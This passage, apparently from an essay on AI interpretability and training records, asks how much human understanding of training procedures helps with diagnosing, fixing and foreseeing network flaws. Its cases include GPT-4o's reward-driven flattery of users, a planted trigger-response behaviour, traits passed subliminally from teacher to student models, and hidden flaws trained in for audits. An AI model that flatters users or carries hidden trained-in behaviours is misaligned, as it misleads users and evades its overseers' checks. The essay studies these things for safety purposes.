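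The staff found this cause without interpreting any weights. They needed records of the rewards and of the model's answers during training. It helped to know that one reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but they may not have needed to know this. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help with the comparison, and a program could compare every reward in the same way without information about its purpose. For this kind of diagnosis, good records may matter more than an understanding of the design.

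Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples is harder. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that developers need to do this to diagnose failures and remove the data that caused them, but that existing methods struggle with the number of parameters in modern language models. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several methods on a small language model after rewarding it for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so the cause of this behaviour was known. The methods picked out the responsible answers more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, which used no information about the behaviour, worked about as well. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model changed a lot, whatever it was learning.

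Nautiyal got a clearer result by retraining. In an earlier version of the experiment, leaving out the rewarded answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while leaving out the same number of other answers made no difference. This kind of experiment can establish a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive. Somebody also has to suspect the right data first. Knowledge of the design helps with this, because an engineer who knows why each dataset was included can start with the most likely candidates.

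An investigation can be useful even if it does not establish the cause. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures, on air crash investigations. If investigators cannot rule out that a factor caused the crash, that can be reason enough to guard against it in future. They can apply this rule to a network only if they have a list of possible factors, and most of that list has to come from what they know about how the network was developed.

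### Repair

Developers can sometimes fix a model without knowing what went wrong. When GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours and would have worked whatever the cause. The company still needed to know the cause to avoid repeating the mistake. Its early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The new reward based on users' ratings had probably made this worse.

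Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained network is expensive to correct because the laboratory has to train the network again. Before paying for this, the laboratory needs some reason to think that the next attempt will be better. It cannot always go back to the previous version instead, since that version may have the same flaw or lack something that users now depend on.

Knowing the cause of a problem does not guarantee a fix either. Battistoli's comment on Schliesser's post also describes a model that Amazon trained on the CVs and later performance of its staff to predict which job applicants would do well. The model learned to mark down CVs with terms that referred to women. According to Battistoli, Amazon had a good idea of what in the data caused this, but reweighting and retraining did not remove the problem, and the company abandoned the project. Without that knowledge,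 it might have spent even longer trying to fix the model.

### Flaws that many models share

Knowing how networks were trained can also show how far a flaw is likely to have spread. Suppose a laboratory trains 50 networks, and each has a 2% chance of being flawed. If the flaws come from accidents in individual training runs, one of the 50 will be flawed on average, and it is practically impossible that all of them are. If the only possible source is the training procedure they share, there is a 98% chance that all 50 are sound and a 2% chance that all 50 are flawed.

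Before anyone finds a flaw, a single network looks equally risky in both cases. Once someone finds a flaw in one network, the chance that the next network has it too is still 2% in the first case but 100% in the second. A hospital that keeps a second network as a backup would need to know which case it is in. Uncertainty about an opaque procedure also matters more when the procedure produces many networks, because if it is bad, all of them are suspect.

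The goblins spread this way. OpenAI found their cause only after it had begun to train GPT-5.5, so the new model had the habit too, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex. Subliminal learning is another possible route, because laboratories often use one model to write training data for others, and a trait could pass from a single teacher to many students that started from the same network. Developers who know which models are related can tell which ones to check.

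Once somebody has found a flaw in one model, a record of the models' ancestry is enough to identify which others might share it. To foresee a shared flaw, people need to understand the training procedure better. For example, an engineer has to recognise that a reward based on users' ratings will push every model trained with it towards flattery. Tests on successive models might eventually show the same pattern, but by then the laboratory may have released several models.

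### How much human understanding was worth

A sceptic can accept that a network's history is evidence about it and still doubt that people would lose much if the design process became opaque, because understanding training procedures has helped them predict so little about networks. OpenAI's staff designed the Nerdy reward and did not expect it to produce references to goblins. They tested each change to GPT-4o separately and did not expect the combination to produce flattery. When Nautiyal trained the same model three times with the same settings but different random seeds, the resulting models gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. These cases fit what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

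Amjith and colleagues provide an even better example for the sceptic. They instructed one teacher model to love cats and another to hate them, then trained student models on the numbers each teacher produced. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Someone who knew about the second teacher's instruction would probably have predicted that its students would name cats less often than the original model did.

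If human understanding is this weak, the gap between the two procedures may be much smaller than it is with the example's invented numbers. If understanding a procedure lowered the share of flawed networks only from 10% to 9%, a network that passed the test would have a 5.3% chance of being flawed without that understanding and a 4.7% chance with it. Few laboratories would slow their work for that difference.

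This is the sceptic's best argument, and it is partly right, but the well-known cases are a biased sample. OpenAI published a report about the goblins because they were a surprise. When an engineer who knows how the signal fades from layer to layer chooses suitable starting weights and the training run succeeds, there is no failure to report. Published surprises therefore show that people's understanding has gaps, but they don't measure how many flaws that understanding has prevented.

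A wrong prediction can also be useful. Someone who knew that the second teacher hated cats would have guessed wrong about what its students liked, but she would have asked them about cats and noticed from their answers that something was odd. Without that knowledge, she would have had no reason to ask about cats rather than any other subject. Similarly, an engineer who knows that users' ratings affect the reward can see that she should test for flattery, even if she can't predict exactly how the model will flatter people.

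The sceptic has a stronger case about the reasons for a design. Much of what helped in these cases was records of facts such as which model wrote the data, what the rewards were, and when a training run began. AI agents can keep such records at least as well as people do. Understanding why a procedure works is most useful before anything has failed, because it can help people foresee a flaw or recognise that the procedure won't suit a new kind of network. It is much harder to say how often it helps in this way.

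A laboratory could measure how much training records and designers' reasons help auditors by extending Marks and colleagues' experiment. It could train hidden flaws into a set of networks and divide the auditors into three groups. All three groups would have the weights, the second would also have the training records, and the third would have the records and the designers' explanation of the design. If the third group found no more flaws than the second, the sceptic would have good evidence that auditors can do without the designers' reasons. The experiment would not show how many flaws those reasons had helped the designers avoid.
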